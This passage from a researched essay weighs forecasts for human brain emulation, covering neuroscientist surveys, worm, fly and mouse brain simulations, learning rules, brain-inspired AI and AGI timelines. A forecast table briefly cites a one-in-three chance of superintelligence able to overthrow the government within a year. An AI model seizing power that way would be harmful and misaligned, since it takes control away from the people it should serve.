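People who expect emulation within decades reply that nobody needs to record a whole human brain. They plan to record neural activity in small animals, scan the same animals' brains, learn how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and then apply this to scans of larger brains. Some evidence suggests this can work. In 2021 researchers measured synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. Many neurons may also share the same rules of plasticity, in which case neuroscientists would need to discover each rule only once. Schons nevertheless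 calls inferring activity from structure "speculative" and says it has been studied surprisingly little.

This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. Price trends can't predict when the rules of plasticity will be discovered, and cheaper microscopes help only if those rules are visible in the tissue. The forecasts for the 2040s and 2060s therefore depend partly on a guess about neuroscience and partly on measured trends. Sandberg makes the guess explicit by giving neuroscience the widest spread of any step in the model, while Schons makes the later dates conditional on success with a small brain.

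That condition provides an early test. Researchers have already recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain, producing the kind of paired data the plan requires. If nobody has used such data to build an accurate emulation of a fish or a fly by 2034, the later dates will have to be pushed back, even if scanning has become cheap.

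## The case that it is possible but about a century away

Forecasts of a human brain emulation by the 2040s or 2060s assume that neuroscientists will soon know which details of a brain to copy. Many neuroscientists doubt that, though few think an emulation is impossible. In the 2024 survey, only about one in ten respondents gave it less than a 10% chance of ever being achievable, but the median estimate of when the odds would reach 50% was 2125.

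In 2026, the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, published the views of six of its researchers in *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. The question was about moving a person's consciousness, which requires more than emulating a brain. Ila Fiete, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences, thought it could be possible. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist, said that "it is hard to imagine how this could be done. But never say never!"

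Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, said scientists don't agree on what a "good enough" copy would be. Some think recordings of brain activity would suffice, while others insist on reproducing the biophysics of the cells. "We don't even have a list of all the circuits in the human brain," he added. The figure of a century comes from the survey. None of the six gave a date for an emulation, but their doubts help explain the figure.

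### Which details hold a memory

In the same survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% of the neuroscientists agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details.

The respondents disagreed about what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a preserved brain, and so about what an emulator should copy. Most thought that structures about 500 nanometres across would matter and that the atomic details of molecules would not. They did not clearly agree about anything in between. A typical protein is about 5 nanometres wide, so the disputed range covers a factor of 100 in length. A scan at the fine end would divide the brain into a million times as many pieces as one at the coarse end.

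The two results are compatible. A memory may consist of strong and weak synapses, but the strength of a synapse can depend on the number and state of its receptor molecules, which an ordinary connectome does not record.

The researchers also asked whether it would be possible in principle to read a specific memory from an ideal snapshot of a whole brain that included the state of every biomolecule. Of those surveyed, 45.6% said yes and 32.1% said no. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing activity. Only 5.2% chose quantum-level properties, so Penrose's theory seems to have little support among them.

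There is good evidence that some stable structure holds long-term memories. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brain activity stops, and the patients still have their memories when they wake. But many synapses sit on tiny bumps called dendritic spines, which disappear from some mature neurons in the cold and grow back in the same places as the tissue warms. Something other than the spines must record where they were. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare memory with genetics. Biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, but nobody has found the equivalent unit for memory.

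### The worm that nobody has emulated

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that carry current directly between cells. Forty years later, nobody has built a model that does everything the worm does.

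Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* describes an early team that used machine learning to choose values for each neuron until a simulated worm responded to a poke as a real one would. But values chosen this way may not resemble the worm's own.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, combined the connectome with detailed models of the worm's cells and body. Researchers had measured only a few of the ion channels that carry current through the cells' membranes, so the project inferred values for others from related channels in different species. The simulated worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues explain that signals pass only from its neurons to its body, and that following a smell, seeking warmth and learning are still goals.

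BAAIWorm, which another team published in 2024, does have sensory feedback, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as a real one does. However, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that BAAIWorm models only 136 neurons, or 45% of the total. That is half the share that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole brain" model. Its connections also have fixed strengths, so it cannot learn, whereas a real worm can learn to seek out a smell it has encountered with food.

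Davy Deng, another of the McGovern students, concludes from the worm that "a wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain". But forty years without success is weaker evidence for his conclusion than it sounds, because for much of that time researchers could not watch the worm's neurons at work. Researchers first controlled the worm's neurons with light in 2005. Even one of the best recent sets of recordings from freely moving worms covers only about 150 neurons, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two readings a second.

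A 2023 study supports Deng more directly. The researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not flow as the connectome would suggest, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Later work has softened this conclusion. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle longstanding brain structure function mystery*, the Princeton neuroscientist Andrew Leifer says of his team's newer findings that "most signaling is happening along the wires". If so, the connectome is a good start for a worm emulation, but not enough by itself.

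In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) argue that it is time to collect the remaining data. They propose running several kinds of experiment on the same worm and combining the results from many worms. Deng likewise wants to know the chemistry of each connection and to record the entire animal as it behaves.

The worm also suggests how long emulation might take after a brain is mapped. If the surveyed neuroscientists' median date of 2045 is right, the worm's emulation will come 59 years after its map. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 more years for a complete map of a mouse brain, which means 2036 to 2041. Adding 59 years gives a mouse emulation around 2095 to 2100. The surveyed neuroscientists expected one in 2065, which implies a gap less than half as long as the worm's.

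### A fly's brain on a computer

A useful model of the fruit fly's brain took far less time. In October 2024, *Nature* published the connectome of an adult fly's brain and a working model based on it in the same issue. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation, which included 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

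The connections and the number of synapses in each came from the connectome. A machine-learning system had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and hence whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. The researchers used general values from earlier work for everything else. Every neuron follows the leaky integrate-and-fire rule with the same settings, and stays silent until something excites it.

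When one neuron fires, it changes the next neuron's input by

±*n* × 0.275 millivolts,

where *n* is the number of synapses between them and the sign is negative if the first neuron inhibits. A resting neuron is 7 millivolts below its firing threshold. Because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, it takes about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once to make a resting neuron fire.

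The 0.275 was the only number the team adjusted. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team chose it so that tasting sugar would activate the neuron that makes the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. That response is therefore not an independent test of the model, but the team had many other tests that were.

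For the largest test, they bred flies in which light would switch on one chosen type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types would move it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, four did. The model was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, but answering "no" every time would have been correct for 92. Across all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were correct. Without this test the figure was 84%, which is a fairer measure because "no" was a less reliable guess in the other tests.

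Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding but would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, and living flies behaved this way. The wiring also mattered. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated the feeding neuron in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all of them before.

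The model did badly with neurons that inhibit others, because in a silent network they have nothing to suppress. Its prediction was also wrong for a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides. The model leaves out gap junctions and internal states such as hunger, so it would predict the same response to sugar from a starving fly and a full one.

Optimists can fairly say that a model built from a connectome and very crude neurons predicted far more than anyone could have guessed from the worm. But the tests covered only feeding and antenna grooming. *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, warns against reading the 91% as the accuracy of an emulated fly.

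### Eon's fly and the worm that walked like one

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is now head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's video shows a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The team connected Shiu's brain model to existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program fed what the body sensed into the brain model and read the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each selected neuron affected turning or speed, and separate programs trained to imitate real flies controlled the legs. Vision had little influence on the simulated fly's behavior,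 and learning, hormones and hunger were largely missing. Eon says its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how little the walking proved. They connected a network based on the *worm's* connectome to a simulated fly body and trained a second network to convert the first network's activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly. Shiu agreed that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

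The criticism applies less to Eon's grooming and feeding, because those depended on pathways that Shiu's team had already tested in living flies. But for the same reason, they were not new evidence about how much a connectome can explain.

Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers should ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. Later in 2026, two studies tested this without any trained parts between the network and its output. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the leg circuits of two flies and compared them with rewired versions. Many rewired networks had a stronger rhythm than the real ones, but opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint, alternated better with the real wiring. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the real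 networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while their best rewired versions scored 0.14 and 0.08.

Minnick and colleagues simulated the brain and nerve cord of a single fly, with 172,433 neurons, and kept the settings from Shiu's model. They put the network in the same kind of body that Eon used and let it search for 32 odour sources among walls.

| Version of the simulated fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
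| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with the same number of connections for each neuron | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The mushroom body is the part of an insect's brain most involved in learning about smells. In a further test, the researchers switched off a successful fly's senses and replayed its leg commands from a slightly different starting direction. The fly then reached only 2% of the sources.

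This is the best evidence so far that a fly's wiring can guide a body without training. But the program used hand-written rules to decide which way the fly should turn, by comparing the odour on the left and right. The network determined how attractive the odour was and how hard to drive the legs.

The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose roles were known from living flies, and only seven met every criterion. The fly's escape reflex failed because it depends on gap junctions, which the connectome leaves out. When the researchers added that connection by hand, the signal got through. This is encouraging if only a few such details are missing, but nobody knows how many are.

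### A mouse's cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025, a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of the mouse's entire cortex, the outer layer of its brain. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

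The neurons are much more realistic than those in the fly model. Each has hundreds of compartments, and the computer took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The team based the cells' properties and the broad layout of their connections on laboratory measurements. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the team had to estimate the individual connections.

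The simulation reproduces ion flow and voltage changes in a cortex at rest. The announcement contains no mention of behaviour or of any comparison with recordings from a living mouse. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that the simulation lacked plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and detailed sensory input.

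Arkhipov thinks that detailed simulations of larger brains may be possible sooner than people expected, and that the Fugaku supercomputer could run a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with its six billion neurons. But he says that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and that a realistic one would need far more experimental data.

The fly models use real wiring but crude neurons. The mouse model's neurons are realistic, but its wiring is estimated. So far, only the fly models have produced a long list of predictions that researchers confirmed in living animals. This suggests that, at least for simple reflexes, knowing the actual connections matters more than modelling each cell in detail.

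### Why plasticity is the hardest gap

The main models of the worm, fly and mouse described above have connections with fixed strengths, so they can't learn. A model like this will respond to a smell the thousandth time just as it did the first, even if every earlier encounter ended badly.

To add learning, modellers need a rule for how each synapse changes. In general terms, the rule is

*w*(after) = *w*(before) + *h*(*w*(before), *a*, *m*),

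where *w* is the synapse's strength, *a* is the recent activity of the two neurons, and *m* is the chemical state around them. To discover *h*, researchers would ideally measure the same synapse before and after an experience.

Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy show the most detail, but they require dead tissue, so researchers cannot use them to see the same synapse both before and after an experience.

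Researchers could compare trained animals with untrained ones, but averages can hide the changes that matter. Suppose training makes half of the synapses 20% stronger and the other half 20% weaker, so the average strength stays the same. If the standard deviation was 50% of the average before training, it would rise only to about 55%. Even if researchers detected that small difference, they wouldn't know which synapses had strengthened or why.

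Some methods allow repeated measurements. With a light microscope, researchers can watch the same dendritic spines near the surface of a living mouse's brain grow, shrink and disappear over weeks. But the microscope can't show most of the molecules involved or image deep into the brain. Researchers can also measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, though those neurons don't receive the signals they would in a working brain.

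The rule may also have to cover changes ranging from those that fade within seconds to the growth and removal of synapses over days. The slower changes depend on which genes are active and which proteins a cell is making, and sleep, stress, hormones and drugs can all alter them. An emulation with a slightly wrong rule might therefore gradually behave less like the original brain, much as a person's moods and memory can change after months on a drug.

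Minnick and colleagues show how much a learning rule can achieve and how it can go wrong. They let a simulated dopamine signal weaken certain synapses leaving the mushroom body, as experiments suggest happens when a real fly learns to avoid an odour. Before training, all 20 simulated flies went to the odour. After receiving the signal together with the odour, none did.

But the flies also avoided the odour if they had received the signal without smelling anything, so what they had learned wasn't about the smell. This happened because about two-thirds of the neurons that should identify odours were active all the time, whereas in a real fly only 5% to 10% respond to any one odour. The researchers then reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. After this change, all 20 flies that had received the signal alone went to the odour, and none of those that had received the signal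 and odour together did.

Optimists can point out that one well-studied rule was enough to make a fly model learn. But the researchers knew what was wrong with the model, and how far to adjust its synapses, only because other scientists had measured the same neurons in living flies. Nobody has comparable measurements for most of the human brain.

### The limits of measuring a living person

*Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement* (2026), a review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues, argues that measurement is now a bigger obstacle than computing. A digital twin is a model of one living person that keeps changing as new measurements of that person arrive. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the review's main claim is that a twin can be only as faithful as its data are detailed,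 complete and up to date.

The data from a living person are very coarse. In 2024 researchers published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex and identified roughly 16,000 neurons in it. An MRI scanner that divides a living brain into cubes of that size gives one reading for all of those neurons. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect twins to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistical estimates for larger regions, and scans of the person's whole brain. Two people with the same MRI scan but different memories could end up with the same twin.

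Researchers have made some progress with updating. A model built in 2025 adjusted itself in real time to electrical recordings from macaques' brains and could detect whether the animals were awake or anaesthetised. But this is still far from tracking individual synapses.

Emulating a preserved brain avoids part of the problem, because a dead brain doesn't change during a scan, even one that takes years. Researchers would still have to work out how its neurons behaved in life. Recording the brain's cells before preserving it would help, as the surveyed neuroscientists also thought, but nobody can do this throughout a human brain. Even in small animals, nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons.

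### Models trained on brain data

Several projects with names like "digital brain" are building models that learn from large amounts of brain data, much as language models learn from text, and are not trying to emulate a brain in this sense. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026. One example is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, announced in November 2026.

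A model of this kind starts with an artificial neural network that need not resemble a brain. Training adjusts the network until it can predict brain activity, such as what a scanner records when someone looks at a picture. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, this is simulation rather than emulation.

Simeon and colleagues, for example, trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The networks didn't simulate the worm's cells or synapses, so nobody could use them to find out what would happen if a particular synapse were missing. Like the language model trained on a diary, a model trained on a person's brain scans would lack any memory that left no trace in the scans.

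Researchers have also combined measured wiring with training. To model the fly's visual system, they took the wiring from the connectome and used training only to find the settings that nobody had measured. According to Troitsky Variant, the model's predictions agreed with about 25 independent studies of real neurons. Fiete finds results like this promising, but says it will be harder to extend the method to a whole brain because nobody knows what most of the circuits do. A forecast for brain emulation should therefore hardly change when a purely trained model gets better at predicting scans, but a model with real wiring that predicted the activity of a whole nervous system would be much more relevant.

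### Results that would change the date

The most useful result would be a worm emulation that learns. Researchers could build it from data on one group of worms, then test it on a task they hadn't used to build it, such as learning that a new smell means food. If it learned at the same rate as living worms, and made the same mistakes when researchers disabled the same neuron in both, it would be hard to dismiss as another model that seems lifelike but doesn't work like a real brain.

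Researchers could then remove one detail at a time, such as neuropeptides or gap junctions, and see which removals made the emulation fail. This would give the first tested list of what an emulator has to measure. A short list would make dates in the 2040s to 2060s more believable, while a long one, with hundreds of molecules at every synapse, would support 2125 or later.

The surveyed neuroscientists' median dates, though, put a human emulation 80 years after a worm emulation and 60 years after a mouse emulation. If those dates are right, success with a mouse should change a forecast for humans more than success with a worm.

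A second important result would be reading a memory from a preserved brain. Researchers could teach each of ten mice one of eight routes through a maze, preserve their brains, and ask another team to name the routes from scans alone. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in a billion attempts. Success would show that a preserved brain holds at least some readable memories, a claim to which the median neuroscientist in the survey gave a 41% chance. It would not show that anyone could make the brain run again. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the memory might be there in a form nobody yet knew how to read.

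Other results would push the date back. The clearest would be a failure to reproduce a worm's behaviour even after researchers had measured its wiring, molecules and activity. Emulation from preserved brains would also look harder if animals kept their memories after losing the relevant synapses, or if the preservation chemicals erased something that memory depends on.

A simulation of a monkey's brain on Fugaku would attract far more attention than any of these worm experiments, but it should barely change the forecast unless it also predicted something about a living monkey. Arkhipov already thinks the computer could run one. There is a clearer deadline for the worm. The surveyed neuroscientists' median date for being 90% confident of a worm emulation was 2055, and if nobody has built one by then, even 2125 will start to look optimistic for a human.

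## The case that capable machines will not need to copy the brain

The gaps in models of the worm matter only to people who want to copy a brain. An engineer who wants a machine that does human work could ignore them, much as aircraft designers ignore feathers. On this view, a human brain emulation may well be decades or a century away, but engineers will build human-level machines sooner by other means.

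### The comparison with flight

A bird's wing holds the bird up and, by flapping, pushes it forward. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley proposed separating these two jobs, with a fixed wing for lift and some other device for thrust, and aeroplanes have worked that way ever since.

People who expect AI to take a long time often point out how complicated, mysterious and efficient the brain is. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, uses the comparison with flight to answer them:

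1. Evolution usually produces complicated, efficient designs that are hard to understand, even where a simple, wasteful one would do the job almost as well or better.
2. The brain would therefore look complicated, mysterious and efficient whether or not a simple design for an intelligent machine exists.
3. These features are therefore almost no evidence that such a machine will be hard to build.

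Suppose a complicated brain had a 99% chance of evolving if a simple design for intelligence exists, and a 100% chance if none does. Finding that the brain is complicated would lower the odds of a simple design by only 1%. This answers the objection that a complicated brain makes a simple design unlikely, but it doesn't show that a simple design exists.

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues dispute the common refrain that "Engineers don't study birds to build better planes". They object that the pioneers of aviation did study birds. Wilbur Wright, for example, noticed that soaring birds twist their wing tips to keep their balance, and the Wright brothers built gliders with wings that twisted. Zador and colleagues also object that aircraft designers are not aiming for "bird-level" flight, whereas a major goal of AI is human-level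 intelligence.

The objection about goals is more serious, and its strength depends on which tasks the machine must do. An airliner carries more than any bird, but it can't catch insects or raise chicks, and an engineer who had to reproduce everything a swallow does would need to learn a lot from swallows. A human-level machine has to do only most human work, which is more like carrying passengers than doing everything a swallow does. But if much of that work needs an ability that only brains have, the comparison fails.

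### What AI took from neuroscience

AI did borrow from the brain, especially early on. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron mathematically, and the artificial neurons in use today descend from theirs. Each computes

*y* = *φ*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*),

where the *x*s are inputs, the *w*s and *b* are numbers that training adjusts, and *φ* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. This is cruder than even the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which at least tracks a voltage over time.

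Convolution, a method for processing images, came partly from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in small patches of what the cat sees. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, a 2026 paper, also credits signal processing and better training methods. A convolutional network slides one detector across the whole image. In a picture 100 pixels square, a 3-by-3 detector fits in 9,604 positions and needs nine weights, while a separate detector for each position would bring the total to 86,436. A brain can't share weights this way, because each patch of cortex has its own synapses.

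The origin of reward learning is more disputed. A program estimates the future reward *V*(*s*) it can expect from each situation *s*. When it receives a reward *r* and moves to a new situation *s*′, it calculates its surprise,

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

and adds a fraction of *δ* to its old estimate. The number *γ*, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Richard Sutton published this method in 1988. Nine years later, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like *δ*: they fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly and less when expected juice doesn't come.

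*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) says that research on animal learning directly inspired reward learning. The 2026 paper traces reward learning to control theory and treats the dopamine result as a later convergence. Sutton drew on both animal learning research and control theory, and neither required looking inside a brain.

Recent systems owe less to neuroscience. Modern language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw information from other words in a text, weighting each by its relevance. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that researchers already valued attention for engineering reasons before the first transformer paper in 2017, because it made training easier to run in parallel and carried information across long texts. Its similarity to human attention has encouraged people to describe these models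 in terms borrowed from brain science, a habit that *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?* (2026) argues against.

*The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, credits breakthroughs in neuroscience with enabling much of deep learning. That is fair for the foundations, but the two most clearly borrowed ideas in language models, artificial neurons and reward learning, both date from before 1990. Ideas now also pass from AI to neuroscience. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, urges neuroscientists to investigate whether brains use the principles behind generative AI.

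### Which routes experts expect

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to a machine that can do most jobs, and let them choose several. Among respondents from the AGI conferences, 46% chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the most-cited AI authors. Only 29 of those authors replied, but if one in ten of all such authors favoured emulation, there would be only about a 5% chance that a sample of 29 included none of them.

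The 46% may reflect the audience as much as the method. Müller and Bostrom had helped to run the AGI conferences in Oxford, and Bostrom had co-written the 2008 study of brain emulation, so people there had probably heard more about emulation than most AI researchers.

Across all the groups, more respondents favored borrowing from the brain than copying it: 42% ticked algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience and 48% ticked cognitive science, while 29% ticked emulation. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which the systems that followed mainly relied on, each got between 35% and 40%.

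Caviola and Saad asked a related question about conscious machines. The figures below are median probabilities.

| Kind of system | Could be conscious in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| No digital mind is ever created | — | 20% |

Respondents thought a brain simulation was the most likely to be conscious but unlikely to come first, partly because they expected it to take so long. One pointed out that many past projects, including part of the Human Brain Project, had fallen short of their goals. The 15% is the chance that a conscious brain simulation will come first, not the chance that one will ever be built. Someone who was certain of one by 2100 could still give the same estimate.

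### What AI can do without a copied brain

Patel recalls that in 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

AI is also speeding up its own development. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Patel, METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic says Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,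 add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

None of these systems contains a connectome or a model of anybody's brain, so great ability in mathematics and programming does not require copying one. It is less certain that all human work can be done this way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, Ramez Naam argues that AI is much less capable in real jobs than on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts implied.

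These achievements also don't show that anyone can emulate a brain, or that the machines are conscious.

### How soon it could happen

In autumn 2026, forecasters moved their dates for this route earlier, partly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is at the early end of the range, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports his view in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its new dates in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* quotes further figures from the group. Kokotajlo, a member of the group, discussed the question with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

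| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| AI Futures Project | AI that makes a company's human AI researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
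| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The forecasts from Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they leave out one way the event might come late or never happen. Several of the targets also cover only research or office work, although a few require more than a typical person can do.

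Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI finds ways to improve AI further, using the same supply of chips. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes a year and each later doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*ⁿ⁻¹ years.

If *q* is 0.7, because better AI outpaces the growing difficulty of the problems, ten doublings take just over three years. If *q* is 1.2, because the easy improvements run out, they take about 26 years. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that the loop will run for long, and puts the chance of such an explosion in the next three years at 10–20%.

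Other methods give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, found early in 2026 that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers at that time gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. The AI Impacts round published in September 2026 brought that date forward to 2042. Different definitions explain some of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

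### The case for going back to the brain

Many neuroscientists think this route will stall unless AI borrows more of the brain's principles, especially those that let animals learn quickly, keep learning and use little energy. They don't generally want to copy a particular brain.

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the models received more than 100,000 times as much language. In some ways this comparison overstates how efficiently the child learns, because the models cover far more subjects, and the child also learns from sight and touch and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Still, a machine that needs thousands of examples to learn a task will do poorly in a job where only five are available.

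*The brain as a blueprint* lists several discoveries that AI researchers could try to apply. One is behavioural timescale plasticity, in which a synapse can change after a single experience, even when the signals are seconds apart. In mice, a cell can begin to respond to a particular place after one visit. Most training methods for neural networks make many small adjustments instead, and training on something new can overwrite what the network had learned.

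A language model in use normally has fixed weights, just as the models of the worm, fly and mouse brains have fixed connections. It can read notes about yesterday's work, but doing the work doesn't change its weights. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that lacking such learning abilities makes current models less productive at work. Kokotajlo expects such limitations to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. A good test would be to give a model an unfamiliar job and see whether it improves over several months as a new employee would, without engineers retraining it.

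Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, adds that researchers should study the varied ways animals survive, not only language and reasoning. This objection is strongest for physical work, because a machine can prove theorems without being able to cross a cluttered room as well as a cat can.

Using far more energy than the brain doesn't by itself rule out a human-level machine. The brain's 20 watts would cost about five cents a day at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine that drew 10 kilowatts, 500 times as much, would cost $24 a day to power, still less than a day's wages in a rich country. The chips would cost more than the electricity. Inefficiency matters more for robots that run on batteries, and for anyone who wants to run billions of machines.

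Emulating a brain wouldn't make a machine as energy-efficient as one. By one estimate, a human brain emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At about 700 watts each, they would use 7 to 28 megawatts. Engineers need different hardware to approach the brain's efficiency. Ordinary computers use much of their energy moving data between memory and processor, and neuromorphic chips keep the two close together to reduce that movement.

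In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. In preliminary tests, the model produced text up to three times as fast as transformer models on a small conventional GPU and used half the energy. Leading language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so the saving may not carry over to them.

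Also in 2025, Yuqi Pan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a family of language models whose artificial neurons send pulses. About 69% of the signals in their scheme were zero, which a suitable chip could skip. The smaller model began answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than a standard transformer, but much of that gain came from a form of attention that needs less computation, not from the pulses. The team trained SpikingBrain by converting an existing conventional model, so it supports the claim that brain-like signalling can save energy more strongly than the claim that AI needs such signalling to become more capable.

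If the neuroscientists are right about learning, dates for human-level machines depend partly on discoveries about the brain. *The brain as a blueprint* accepts that gaps in neuroscience hold back brain-inspired algorithms. A forecaster who thinks fast learning requires such a discovery should use a wider range of dates than the trend in AI ability suggests. Engineers still wouldn't have to wait for an emulation, because they could use a learning rule from the hippocampus without mapping a whole brain.

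### Why a date for machines is not a date for a brain copy

A forecast for human-level machines affects a forecast for emulation in two opposite ways. Machines that can do research could make emulation feasible sooner, but they could also remove the commercial reason to build one. Let *H* be the event that human-level machines exist by 2045, and *E* the event that someone has emulated a human brain by 2075. Then

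P(*E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) + P(not *H*) × P(*E* | not *H*),

where P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of an emulation if the machines exist.

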